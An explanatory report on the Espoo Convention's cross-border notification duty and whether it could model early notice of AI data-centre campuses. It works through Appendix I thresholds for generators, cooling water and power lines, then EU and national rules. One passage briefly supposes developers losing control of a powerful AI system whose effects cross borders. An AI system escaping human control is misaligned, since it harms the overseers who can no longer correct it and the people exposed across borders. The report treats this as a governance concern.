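# The Espoo Convention's duty to notify neighbouring states, and whether it could be a model for early notice of AI campuses

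## What the Espoo Convention does, and why early notice of AI campuses is wanted

The Espoo Convention is an environmental treaty, mostly between European states. If a large project, such as a power station or motorway, is likely to cause significant environmental harm in neighbouring countries, the government considering it must tell those countries before deciding whether to approve it. The treaty's full name is the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context. Governments adopted it in Espoo, Finland, on 25 February 1991, under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and it came into force on 10 September 1997. It applies to projects from cross-border bridges to nuclear power plants, according to UNECE's public guide, *The right to have your voice heard and the Espoo Convention*.

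Companies are building data centres for artificial intelligence that need as much electricity as a city. Outsiders estimate the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and press reports, often when construction is well under way. A duty to give advance notice, modelled on the Convention's, is one way for other governments to learn of them sooner.

### From Trail Smelter to a duty to warn

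Before the Convention, the law on cross-border pollution helped mostly after the damage was done. The usual example is the Trail Smelter dispute, which UN Today gives as the treaty's origin. Fumes from a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged property in the United States. The two governments agreed in 1935 to go to arbitration, and an American, a Canadian and a Belgian arbitrator issued awards in 1938 and 1941, both included in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). Lawyers remember the second award for its statement, reproduced by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its ..." so as to injure another by fumes. The tribunal applied this only where the case was of serious consequence and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

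The 1941 award also dealt with future harm, but from a smelter that both sides already knew well. Nobody can supply clear and convincing evidence of fumes from a plant that has not been built, and the Convention addresses this earlier stage. Its consolidated text, UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), ties the duty to an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a national procedure for evaluating a project's likely effects on the environment. The state under whose jurisdiction the project would take place, called the Party of origin, must ensure that the project is assessed before authorising it. A state likely to experience effects across the border is called an affected Party. A project can have several Parties of origin and several affected Parties, and a country can be both when a pipeline or bridge crosses its border.

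### Members, institutions and procedure

The Convention has 45 Parties, made up of 44 states and the European Union, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*). Canada is the only Party outside Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. It joined with a reservation excluding projects outside its federal government's powers of environmental assessment, and eight European states objected. The United States signed in 1991 but never ratified, so the Convention still doesn't apply across the US-Canada border, which the Trail smelter's fumes crossed. China is not a Party either. A 2001 amendment would open membership to every UN member state once enough Parties ratify it. The Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026) records that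 in June 2026 the EU was still calling on the United Kingdom and Armenia to ratify the amendment.

States use the Convention routinely. UN Today reports more than 1,000 transboundary cases under the Convention and its Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment, a sister treaty that covers plans and programmes. That figure is a rounded minimum, and it is old: the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported over 1,000 applications of the Convention when governments were still planning their recovery from COVID-19.

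Two bodies oversee the Convention. The Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all members, reviews how the Convention is working and adopts amendments and decisions on compliance. Each state has one vote, but the EU may cast its members' 27 votes for them on matters within its competence. The United Nations scheduled the Meeting's tenth session for 1 to 4 December 2026 in Geneva. The Implementation Committee, a smaller body of independent experts, examines whether Parties comply and recommends findings to the Meeting. UN Today describes the Committee's approach as constructive and non-adversarial.

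An official in the Party of origin first checks whether the project is a kind of activity listed in the Convention's Appendix I and whether it is likely to cause significant adverse impact across the border. If so, the Party of origin notifies the possible affected Party as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. The affected Party replies by a deadline, and if it declines to take part or doesn't reply, the Convention's later steps no longer apply. Otherwise it receives the assessment documents, its public can comment, and the two governments consult. The Party of origin then makes the decision, taking due account of what it has heard, and sends it to its neighbour with reasons. The neighbour has no veto. A state that has not been notified but believes itself at risk can ask for information and, if the two sides disagree about the likely harm, turn to an inquiry commission.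 National laws that protect commercial secrets and national security apply throughout.

### What an AI campus is

An AI campus is a site of one or more buildings that houses a very large number of AI chips and the equipment to power and cool them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, similarly counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The buildings need not be networked together.

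There are two common ways to state the size of a campus. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, in megawatts (MW), leaving out cooling and other overheads. Computing capacity is usually given in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites at the end of November 2026 were these:

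| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The two measures rank the sites differently. New Carlisle has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, presumably because the sites use different chips. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Together, the 99 sites in Epoch's data have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

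These figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), estimates that the true value is within a factor of 1.4 of its figure about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that range is roughly 890 to 1,740 MW. An earlier version of the ranking, dated 6 November, placed Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, so the figure rose by 300 MW in under a month. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. According to another Epoch AI count, the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

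Most of these campuses are in the United States, many of them far from any border. But DayOne has two in and around Johor Bahru in Malaysia, across a narrow strait from Singapore. Another campus, at Sines, is in Portugal, a Party to the Convention. Epoch AI expects the Sines campus to grow from about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 to 470,000 by September 2027.

### Why a state would want to hear before construction

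A government worried about a neighbour's AI work would most like to know what the chips are running, but that is hard to find out. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that even developers have difficulty verifying many properties of their own models. Computing hardware is easier to check because it is physical, can be counted, and sits in large clusters that outsiders can detect. The sites also need power and cooling equipment, and Epoch AI can often estimate from the visible cooling equipment alone how much power the chips inside could use.

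So the building is a fairly loose proxy. Epoch AI points out that a data centre need not be devoted entirely to one training run. Operators can run many jobs side by side, or split a site between customers. A foreign government notified of a campus would learn how much computing its neighbour will be able to do there, but not how much of that will go into training a new model.

Epoch AI, a research group, can already find AI campuses through satellite images and permits, so official notice would mainly give governments more time. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, and its *AI data centers* says that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. A government that relies on satellite images therefore learns of a site after construction has begun, perhaps eighteen months before it opens. Notice could also provide the planned final size, the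 timetable and the name of the authority that will decide, none of which a satellite image can show. It could also cover smaller sites, which are harder to find.

Notice is most useful before anyone has spent much money. AI campuses cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and a government that has let a company spend that much will be reluctant to ask it to move or redesign the site. UNECE's guide gives an invented example of how early talks help. Fantasia plans a hydroelectric barrage near its border, and Arcadia, which is upstream, fears for its farmland. Because the two countries are talking before construction, Fantasia's engineers can add a bypass channel that keeps the river lower, and Arcadia grudgingly accepts. For an AI campus, the equivalent change might be a different source of cooling water or equipment for checking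 how the site is used. The Scientific Advisory Board mentions that operators could retrofit tamper-detecting power meters, but installing them during construction should be easier.

Early notice can delay construction. In the invented case, Arcadia's consultation takes much longer than Fantasia's own, and the Fantasians wait months to build. That is a long delay for a project that takes less than two years. Some governments would also object to the disclosure itself, because a site's location and capacity can reveal other strategically valuable information, a difficulty that the Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges.

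### Two purposes that need separate treatment

The reasons for wanting notice fall under two heads, and a duty written for one may be of little use for the other.

One reason for wanting early notice is local environmental harm. A campus near a border may send generator exhaust or noise into the neighbouring country, or make a river that flows there warmer and lower. The Convention exists to prevent this kind of harm, but it is unclear whether data centres fall within the types and sizes of project listed in Appendix I. Legal research on the cross-border harm from data centres has begun. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, a preprint, tries to quantify the cross-border effects of 247 AI projects announced between 2018 and 2025, especially carbon intensity and water stress.

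The other is a growing capacity to train or run powerful AI. A government with this concern fears that a rival is pulling ahead in a technology with military uses, or that developers will lose control of a system whose effects cross borders. The Scientific Advisory Board sees a real risk that such developments heighten tension between states and lead to an arms race, and argues that trusted information could reduce that risk.

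The Convention's negotiators did not have this second purpose in mind, and the definitions in UNECE's text fit it badly. An "impact" is an effect on the environment, including human health and safety, which could support a legal argument for notice. But a transboundary impact must have its physical origin at least partly in another Party's territory, and it must not be exclusively global. The argument looks weak because a lawyer would have to trace a future harm to one particular building before anyone has trained the model that might cause it, even though the same model could later run on rented chips in a third country.

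A deeper problem is that a country's distance from an AI campus has very little bearing on its exposure to a powerful system trained there. Fumes and river water reach the nearest countries first, so the Convention can base notice on which countries are likely to be affected. But if developers at Sines trained a dangerous model, Spain would have no better claim to a warning than Japan. Environmental risk and AI risk can also call for notice of different sites. A vast campus in the interior of a large country, running on hydropower, might do its neighbours no environmental harm and still matter a great deal to anyone tracking AI chips. An ordinary data centre with diesel generators on a border river could harm its neighbours but matter little for tracking chips.

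No published proposal appears to use the Convention as a model for the second purpose, though two lines of work come close. The Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their own government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the computing power would check that notice before granting access. Like the Convention, this system asks for notice beforehand, but the trigger is a training run, which may come long after the campus has opened, and the notice would not go to neighbouring states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the human right to life already obliges states to act against threats from AI, from the design phase to a system beyond human control, including threats that arise on their territory and reach people in another state. If that is right, existing law gives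 states a reason to take the second purpose seriously, but much more argument would be needed to get from a duty to protect life to a duty to tell other governments about a building.

At a working group in Geneva in June 2026, delegates to the Convention discussed using AI software to help prepare environmental assessments, rather than early notice of AI campuses. The EU had reservations about setting up a formal task force even on the use of such software.

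## Deciding whether a project must be notified, with an AI campus as the test case

A state has to notify its neighbours of a project only if the project needs a decision by a public authority, is listed in the Convention's Appendix I, and is likely to cause significant adverse impact across the border. A new AI campus will nearly always need such a decision. Appendix I does not list data centres, but it does list some of the other works that come with a campus. Whether a particular campus must be notified therefore depends mostly on how it gets its power and cooling.

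### A decision by a competent authority

UNECE's consolidated text of the Convention defines a proposed activity as an activity, or a major change to one, that is "subject to a decision of a competent authority" under a national procedure. The authority can be a local or regional body as well as a ministry, according to UNECE's *Guidance on the Practical Application of the Espoo Convention*, an officials' handbook drafted under the leadership of Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden. A project that needs no authority's permission falls outside the Convention, however large it is.

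Data centres often need several permits. In Germany, the building needs a permit under state law, and fuel-burning generators with more than 50 MW of thermal input need a separate emissions permit, according to the European Best Friends network's *Power and Place* (2026), a guide by six law firms to data-centre rules in seven European countries. France also handles environmental and building permits separately. An official who handles the generators may therefore never consider the whole campus, and it can be unclear which decision should prompt a notice.

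The words "major change" matter because AI campuses tend to grow in phases, but the Espoo Convention sets no size at which a change becomes major. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 UNECE treaty that gives the public a say in environmental decisions, has a clearer rule. Under its list of projects, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *List of Activities Referred to in Article 6, Paragraph 1 (a)*, an extension counts as a listed activity if it meets the threshold by itself. A weaker rule covers smaller extensions.

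The Aarhus rule is easy to apply but also easy to get round. Suppose a campus grows in four phases, each pumping 4 million cubic metres of groundwater a year. Both treaties set the threshold at 10 million. The third phase takes the site's total past that threshold, although no single phase comes near it. Under the Espoo Convention, an official could treat the third phase as a major change to a project that is now large enough for the list, but the text does not require this.

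Some growth may need no new decision. Conventional server racks draw 5 to 10 kilowatts each, according to the European Best Friends network, and the densest AI racks commonly draw 50 to 150. An operator can add a lot of computing capacity without applying for anything by swapping old chips for newer ones inside an approved building, within its existing power and cooling.

### Numbers, words and types

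Appendix I has 22 entries. Some define a project by a numerical threshold, some by a word such as "large", and some by type alone. A few combine these methods.

The most important numerical entry for an AI campus covers power stations and other combustion installations with a heat output of 300 MW or more. Groundwater schemes count from 10 million cubic metres a year, and overhead power lines count if they carry 220 kilovolts or more and run for over 15 km. A numerical threshold lets an official decide from the developer's application whether a project is on the list, and lets the developer know the answer in advance. It also lets the developer avoid being listed by staying just below the threshold, even though a 299 MW plant pollutes about as much as a 301 MW one. A threshold is also unclear if the quantity it measures is unclear, which is a real difficulty with "heat output".

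Seven entries indicate size with a word instead of a figure. They cover "major" ironworks, steelworks and non-ferrous metal plants, quarries and mines, storage facilities for petroleum and chemicals, and wind farms, as well as "large" dams, "large-diameter" pipelines and the deforestation of "large areas". Officials can adapt the word's meaning to the location, since a dam that is modest on the Danube may be large on a mountain stream, and they can keep using the word as technology changes. But the two governments can interpret it differently, and the one that wants the project built interprets it first. UNECE's guidance suggests that neighbours agree on figures for "large" and "major" between themselves.

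Other entries name only a type of project. Crude oil refineries, motorways, integrated chemical installations and plants for reprocessing nuclear fuel are covered at any size. So are nuclear reactors, apart from research installations for producing and converting nuclear material with a continuous thermal power of no more than 1 kilowatt. Developers can't avoid these entries by keeping a project just below a size threshold. But the entries also take in small and fairly harmless projects, which officials then have to filter out by asking whether the effects would be significant. A list of types also covers only what its drafters thought of, and they weren't thinking of AI campuses when governments wrote the list in 1991 or rewrote it in 2004.

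At Cavtat in Croatia in 2004, the Meeting of the Parties replaced the whole of Appendix I, which originally had 17 entries. The new list, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2004 Second Amendment to the Espoo Convention* (2004), added transfers of water between river basins, waste-water treatment plants, intensive poultry and pig farms, overhead power lines and wind farms. It also widened some older entries, for example by adding new four-lane roads of 10 km or more and the dismantling of nuclear reactors. The decision refers to the Aarhus Convention and the EU's directives on environmental assessment, and one of its stated aims is better synergy with other environmental agreements. The addition of power lines is the change that matters for an AI campus. The amendment took thirteen years to come into force and binds only the Parties that have ratified it.

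The two UNECE lists still differ a good deal, as these entries show:

| Project | Espoo Convention | Aarhus Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Combustion plant | 300 MW heat output | 50 MW heat input |
| Groundwater | 10 million m³ a year | 10 million m³ a year |
| Overhead power lines | 220 kV or more, over 15 km | 220 kV or more, over 15 km |
| Paper and board | 200 tonnes a day | Over 20 tonnes a day |
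| Pipelines | "Large-diameter" | Over 800 mm wide and 40 km long |
| Dams | "Large" | Over 10 million m³ of water held back |
| Petroleum and chemical storage | "Major" | 200,000 tonnes or more |

The Aarhus threshold for combustion plant is a sixth of the Espoo one, which makes sense given what each treaty is for. The Aarhus list determines when people have a right to take part in a decision, often about a nearby plant, and a 50 MW plant can matter a great deal to them. Fewer plants of that size will affect another country. Where the Espoo list gives only a word instead of a number, two governments that want to agree on a number could reasonably start from the Aarhus figure, although it doesn't bind them for this purpose.

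The Aarhus list also has a catch-all entry for any other activity for which national law provides for public participation in an environmental assessment. A data centre that goes through such an assessment is therefore on the list. Appendix I to the Espoo Convention has no similar entry.

### Likely and significant harm

Even a listed project requires notice only if it is likely to cause a significant adverse impact across the border. The Convention sets no numerical threshold for "likely" or "significant". The Party of origin makes the first judgement, since it must notify any Party "which it considers may be an affected Party". "May" is a slightly lower bar than "likely", so once a project meets the condition, notice goes to every Party that may be affected, not only those likely to be.

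In its guidance, UNECE advises states to consider notifying neighbours even when significant harm looks unlikely, and to let them decide whether to take part. Otherwise, it warns, states risk the embarrassment of a neighbour asking about a project that is already past the assessment stage. In several cases the affected state wanted only to be kept informed. Lithuania sometimes sends other Parties information about projects that are highly unlikely to affect them significantly, according to its Ministry of Environment's *Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*.

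Distance alone doesn't determine whether a project must be notified. Most cases involve adjoining countries, but the guidance notes that air and water pollution can travel much further and that a project may affect migrating species. It also mentions activities with links to climate change. That is hard to reconcile with the treaty's exclusion of effects that are exclusively global, and a government seeking notice of a distant campus only because of its carbon emissions would have a weak case.

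### Bringing in a project that is not listed

Under Article 2(5), the Convention can also cover projects that Appendix I does not list. If one of the Parties concerned asks, the Parties must discuss whether an unlisted project is likely to cause significant harm across the border. If they agree that it is, they treat the project as though it were listed.

Appendix III offers criteria for those discussions, under the headings of size, location and effects. A project meets the size criterion if it is large for its type. A campus with 1,000 MW of IT power would qualify easily, since Epoch AI's estimates put only two sites in the world above that level in November 2026. The location criterion covers projects in or near wetlands, national parks and other sensitive sites, and projects in places where they would probably affect the population significantly. The effects criterion covers serious harm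 to people or valued species, threats to the way an area is used, and extra loads that the environment cannot sustain. A campus could meet it by drawing down an aquifer that farmers across the border also use. The Parties must consider both projects close to a border and remote ones whose effects reach far from the site.

Article 2(5) is weak because it requires governments to discuss an unlisted project but not to reach agreement. A state that wants the campus built can attend the discussions, say that it sees no likely harm, and continue with its own procedure. An inquiry commission can advise when governments disagree about harm from a listed project, but it has no role for an unlisted one unless both sides want it. States also don't have to announce unlisted projects, so the neighbour must first find out about the campus in some other way, which is the problem early notice was supposed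 to solve.

A working paper by UNECE (2000) goes further than the treaty text on hazardous activities. It proposes that, once discussions under Article 2(5) have begun, such an activity should have an environmental assessment if a risk assessment has found that an accident would be likely to affect another country. Under this proposal, the discussions could lead to an assessment without a separate agreement.

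Neighbouring countries that expect the question to recur can agree in advance which projects require notification. Appendix VI allows them to set thresholds based on a project's location, nature or size. According to the guidance, such an agreement could also add kinds of project that always need a cross-border assessment, so two countries could already add data centres.

### A 1,000 MW campus with its own power plant

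A campus with 1,000 MW of IT power would be about the size of Amazon's site at New Carlisle. Its electricity demand would depend on its power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. Germany requires a ratio of 1.2 or lower for data centres that start operating after June 2026, and the European Best Friends network puts the global average nearer 1.58. At 1.2, the campus would need 1,200 MW of electricity.

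Many developers would prefer to take all their power from the grid, but they may have to wait. In France the standard connection procedure takes seven to ten years. More and more developers are generating power on site because the grid expands too slowly for them, according to 2026 guidance for banks on financing data centres, which the engineering firm Arup wrote for the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social standards for lenders. Gas is a common choice.

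A gas plant could bring the campus under Appendix I. The 300 MW threshold refers to heat, and a plant turns only part of its heat into electricity. From 300 MW of heat, a plant generates 120 MW of electricity at 40% efficiency and 180 MW at 60%, which a very good combined-cycle plant can reach. A plant that supplied only 10 to 15% of this campus's electricity would therefore meet the threshold. One that supplied all of it would produce 2,000 to 3,000 MW of heat, about seven to ten times the threshold.

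These figures assume that "heat output" means the heat released by burning the fuel, which is close to the energy in the fuel. The Aarhus list uses "heat input", so a lawyer might argue that "output" must mean something else, such as the heat left over after the plant has generated its electricity. The threshold would then correspond to 200 MW of electricity at 40% efficiency and 450 MW at 60%.

The first reading seems better. Under the second, an efficient plant could burn 50% more fuel than an inefficient one before reaching the list, which is odd in a treaty concerned with pollution. National rules on data centres also tend to use the thermal input or capacity of the generators. A plant that powers the whole campus would be on the list under either reading, because even its left-over heat would come to at least 800 MW. The choice of reading could decide whether a smaller plant is listed.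 A 200 MW plant with an efficiency of 60% burns fuel at 333 MW, which puts it on the list under the first reading, but it has only 133 MW of heat left over, which keeps it off under the second.

If the developer chose a nuclear reactor to power the campus instead, the reactor would be on the list whatever its size. Technology companies have shown interest in small reactors, and Tsougka and Warso (2025), in *From innovation to overshoot*, mention Google's agreement with the reactor company Kairos Power.

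### Adding up the backup generators

Most campuses will take at least some of their power from the grid and keep generators for when it fails. Operators typically size these to carry the site's full load. The European Best Friends network equates 20 MW of thermal capacity with about 7.5 MW of diesel generation, an efficiency of 37.5%. At that rate, a generator that supplies 3 MW of electricity has a thermal capacity of 8 MW, too small for any official to look for it in Appendix I. But this campus would need 400 of them, not counting spares, with a combined thermal capacity of 3,200 MW.

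For a campus that relies on the grid, the most important question is therefore whether officials add the generators together. If they do, the threshold corresponds to about 112 MW of backup power, or a campus with some 94 MW of IT power. Every site in Epoch AI's top five is several times that size. If they don't, even the largest campus in the world could have a full set of diesel generators without reaching the list's threshold.

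Appendix I has no rule on adding units together. The best evidence for doing so comes from national and EU law. The Dutch threshold for assessing combustion plant is also 300 MW, and in 2024 the Netherlands' Council of State, its highest administrative court, confirmed that it applies to all the combustion installations at a data centre combined. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive treats technically connected units under one operator as a single installation. Neither determines what the Convention means, but both approaches are sensible, because the generators serve one site, would start together in a power cut and would release exhaust into the same air. Counting them separately would also let developers avoid the threshold by buying smaller machines.

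Backup generators hardly ever run, which is the usual objection to counting them. But running time affects whether the harm is significant, which is a separate condition from being listed in Appendix I. The Appendix I entry depends on capacity and makes no exception for idle plants, so a set of generators could well be on the list and still need no notice. To judge significance, an official would have to look at how often the operator tests them, how long a serious power cut might last, and how close the nearest people across the border live. A few hours of testing a month, 50 km from the frontier, is unlikely to cause significant harm across the border.

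Operators can also avoid the issue through design, for example by using batteries, which Appendix I does not list, for backup power. A campus used for training may need less backup than one that answers users' requests all day, because training can stop and resume from a saved copy.

### Water for cooling

The groundwater entry depends on how much water the cooling system uses. The standard measure is water usage effectiveness, which the Equator Principles guidance defines as annual water consumption divided by the energy that the computing equipment uses. A long-quoted industry average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour dates from when most data centres were conventional. It is probably high for a new AI campus, so it works best as an upper estimate.

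Tsougka and Warso calculate that a constant load of 100 MW uses about 876 gigawatt-hours a year. Our campus, running at full load, would use ten times that, or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, it would consume about 15.8 million cubic metres a year. If all of that were groundwater, the campus would be well over the threshold of 10 million. A site with the same cooling would reach the threshold at about 634 MW of IT power. The five largest campuses in Epoch AI's November ranking are all above that level, though the fifth, at 636 MW, is only just above it.

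The result is very sensitive to the type of cooling:

| Water use (litres per kWh) | Annual use at 1,000 MW (million m³) | IT power at which a site reaches 10 million m³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 15.8 | 634 MW |
| 1.14 | 10.0 | 1,000 MW |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 2,283 MW |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 5,708 MW |

The lower figures are illustrations. Evaporative systems, which remove heat by turning water into vapour, save energy but need a lot of water. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the chips. Tsougka and Warso report that many AI data centres are adopting liquid cooling, partly because air often cannot cool such dense hardware well enough, and that it can reduce direct water use. But the loop still has to release its heat. The site uses very little water if the loop does this through dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, but the saving may be small if it feeds an evaporative tower.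 An official therefore cannot rule out the groundwater entry just because the cooling is listed as "closed-loop" on a planning application.

The entry counts water abstracted, while water usage effectiveness counts water consumed. Evaporative towers also drain off some water to stop salts building up, so a site takes in more than it consumes and would reach the threshold somewhat earlier than the table indicates. But few sites will take all their water from wells, and river water, sea water and treated sewage do not count towards this entry. Water from a public supply is a harder case because the supplier may pump it from the ground, and the supplier's scheme would then be the project to examine.

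The only entry specifically for river water covers very large transfers between river basins. One of its two thresholds is 100 million cubic metres a year, more than six times what this campus would use in the upper case. No entry covers warm water discharged into a river, although this is one of the more plausible ways a campus could affect the next country downstream. Dutch law requires a permit when a site's cooling water carries more than 50 MW of heat into surface water, and the European Best Friends network describes that level as routine for very large data centres.

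### The other works on the site

A campus also needs cables, fuel and roads, and perhaps its own renewable power. Most of these works either are not listed in Appendix I or do not meet its criteria.

| Work | Entry in Appendix I | Result for a 1,000 MW campus |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead power line | 220 kV or more, over 15 km | Listed if the connection point is far away |
| Underground cable or substation | None | Not listed |
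| Gas pipeline | "Large-diameter" | Depends on how the two states read the word |
| Diesel storage | "Major" | Probably not listed |
| Wind farm | "Major" | Probably listed if it supplies much of the power |
| Solar farm or batteries | None | Not listed |

By a rough calculation, running all the generators for two days would take about 13,000 tonnes of diesel. That is a lot to store beside a data centre, but it is less than a tenth of the Aarhus list's 200,000-tonne threshold for storage.

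Power lines are more promising. A site that needs 1,200 MW will normally connect at high voltage, so whether the project must be notified will depend on the length of the line. Developers look for land near a substation with spare capacity, partly to keep that line short. If they can't find any, a line of over 15 km is quite possible.

A notice about a power line may reveal little about the campus, though, because the grid company usually builds the line and applies for permission, which makes the line the proposed activity. The same is true of a power station that a separate company builds next door. Under the Equator Principles guidance, lenders start with the data centre and ask what else it depends on. A new substation, line or gas plant can count as an "associated facility" if it would not exist without the data centre and the data centre would not be viable without it. The Convention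 has no such rule, but its Appendix II requires the assessment documents to describe a project's purpose, so the neighbour should eventually learn what the power is for.

Because of these gaps, two campuses with identical chips and the same computing capacity, both 10 km from the same frontier, can be treated differently. Suppose the first has a 1,200 MW gas plant. The plant is on the list, it runs all year, and its exhaust could plausibly worsen the air in the next country, so the Party of origin should notify. The second takes its power through a short line from a nearby substation, cools its chips with dry coolers and uses batteries for backup. Nothing at that site is on the list, so the neighbouring country has no right to be notified. None of the 22 entries is based on the number of chips or IT power.

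### How EU and national law treat data centres

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Directive has much the same gap. Its first annex lists projects that always need an assessment, and its second lists projects that national authorities consider case by case. Neither lists data centres. Member states usually handle them through broader categories in the second annex, such as urban development or industrial estates, and have discretion over which data centres to assess.

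In practice, backup generators often bring a data centre into the system. The European Best Friends network reports this for each of the countries below, and the thresholds differ widely. The last column shows how large a campus would have to be for its generators to reach each threshold. As before, this assumes diesel generators with an efficiency of 37.5%, no spares, and a ratio of total power to IT power of 1.2.

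| Rule | Thermal capacity of generators | Approximate IT power of the campus |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, case-by-case screening | 50 MW | 16 MW |
| Italy, full assessment | 150 MW | 47 MW |
| Germany, full assessment | 200 MW | 63 MW |
| Netherlands | 300 MW | 94 MW |

A German bill would raise the country's threshold to 300 MW. In France, too, whether a project needs an assessment depends mainly on the installed power of generators and other equipment. All of these thresholds are low for an AI campus. A site with 1,000 MW of IT power and a full set of diesel generators would need an assessment in Germany and Italy, where it would exceed the thresholds several times over, and it would also be far above the Dutch threshold.

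A domestic assessment doesn't guarantee notice abroad, but the two are more closely linked under EU law than under the Convention. Article 7 of the EIA Directive separately requires a member state to inform another member state of a project likely to have significant effects there. This duty covers projects that the Directive brings under assessment, including those in its second annex. A data centre that national authorities assess as an urban development project could therefore require notice to another member state even if no part of it appears in the Convention's Appendix I. The Article 7 duty applies only between EU members, so it would not entitle Ukraine or Switzerland to notice.

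Authorities can also fail at the earlier step of screening a project for environmental assessment at home, and are then unlikely to notice its effects abroad. In January 2026 the British government conceded, in a court case led by the campaign group Foxglove, that a 90 MW data centre had received consent without adequate screening. According to the European Best Friends network, this was the first successful environmental challenge to a data-centre consent in the United Kingdom. If 90 MW was the site's total demand, enough diesel generators to meet it would have a combined thermal capacity of around 240 MW, which is below the Convention's threshold.

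Some governments are trying to approve data centres faster. In 2026 Italy introduced a single procedure that combines planning and environmental approvals and normally takes no more than ten months. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed that every member state designate at least one zone where data centres would get a decision within twelve months. The Netherlands, by contrast, prohibits new data centres that cover more than 10 hectares and have a grid connection of 70 MW or more.

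There seems to be no public record of a state notifying its neighbours of a data centre under the Convention. This may simply reflect where developers have built so far and the lack of an entry in Appendix I to prompt officials. The question could arise at Eemshaven, a Dutch port on the estuary that the Netherlands shares with Germany. The port is in Het Hogeland, one of two northern municipalities where an exception in the Dutch rules allows existing sites to expand. An official there would have to decide whether an expansion was a major change, whether to count the old generators along with the new ones, and whether their exhaust or the site's cooling water was likely to do significant harm on the German side.

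## Sending the notice, consulting, and taking the decision

Once an official has decided that a project needs notice, Articles 3 to 7 of the Convention govern the rest of the procedure. They contain no deadline in days or months, so governments must decide what counts as a "reasonable" time.

### Who sends the notice, and who receives it

Under UNECE's text, the Party of origin chooses which countries to notify. A government planning a plant on a river could therefore notify the next country downstream but not the one after that. The country left out can ask for information and talks under separate rules for projects it was not notified about.

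No article requires the sender to send UNECE a copy of the notice. The treaty therefore creates no central register of notices, and anyone outside the two governments depends on what those governments choose to publish.

Within the Party of origin, the office that knows about the project is often not the one that deals with foreign governments. The competent authority, which may be local, handles the application, while a Point of Contact designated by each Party deals with other Parties and UNECE's secretariat. UNECE's guidance recommends national rules that divide the work between the two, and attributes some past difficulties to poor or overcomplicated organisation within a state. Data centres seem especially exposed to this problem because a municipal planning office may be handling its first very large site. If that office never tells the Point of Contact about the project, no notice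 goes out.

### How early is "as early as possible"?

The Party of origin must notify its neighbour as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. The requirement to notify "as early as possible" is hard to enforce, because a government can nearly always argue that it needed more time to understand the project. Informing the public sets a firm deadline, but its timing depends on national procedure. One country may inform its public when the developer first proposes what to study, and another only when the studies are complete.

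When France joined the convention, it declared that it read the treaty as requiring notice to the neighbour no later than the distribution of the assessment documents, if that is how the public learns of a project. InforMEA, a UN-backed portal for environmental treaties, reproduces the declaration. The duty to notify as early as possible still applies, but a government that relied only on the later limit could send its notice after the developer had chosen a site, compared the alternatives and paid for the studies.

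A company's announcement probably doesn't trigger the deadline for notice, which depends on when the Party of origin informs its public. A developer could present a campus to investors months before any authority published anything, and the neighbouring government would learn of it from the newspapers without the Party of origin missing the deadline.

Article 2(11), which the 2004 amendment added, encourages earlier involvement. Many countries hold a "scoping" procedure before the studies begin, to decide what the assessment documents must cover. If the Party of origin plans one, the affected Party "should to the extent appropriate" have the chance to take part. This is weaker than a duty, but a neighbour that takes part can ask for a study of winter air quality in its border towns, for example, instead of only being able to complain later that the study is missing.

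UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the thirteenth meeting* (2025) lists eight Parties that had not ratified the 2004 amendment as of September 2025: Armenia, Belarus, Belgium, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and the United Kingdom. Under the Convention, these Parties are not bound by the scoping clause or the longer list of projects in Appendix I.

UNECE advises officials to contact the other country's Point of Contact well before the formal notice, so that it has time to organise itself. This takes little effort, but it doesn't replace the formal notice, and a government that has had only a phone call can't point to the date its rights began.

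### The contents of the notice

A notice must describe the project and include any available information on its possible effects across the border. It must also state what kind of decision the authority may take and set a reasonable time for the reply. The notice may include the schedule for comments and fuller information on the project and its likely harm. Otherwise, the Party of origin sends these once the neighbour has agreed to take part.

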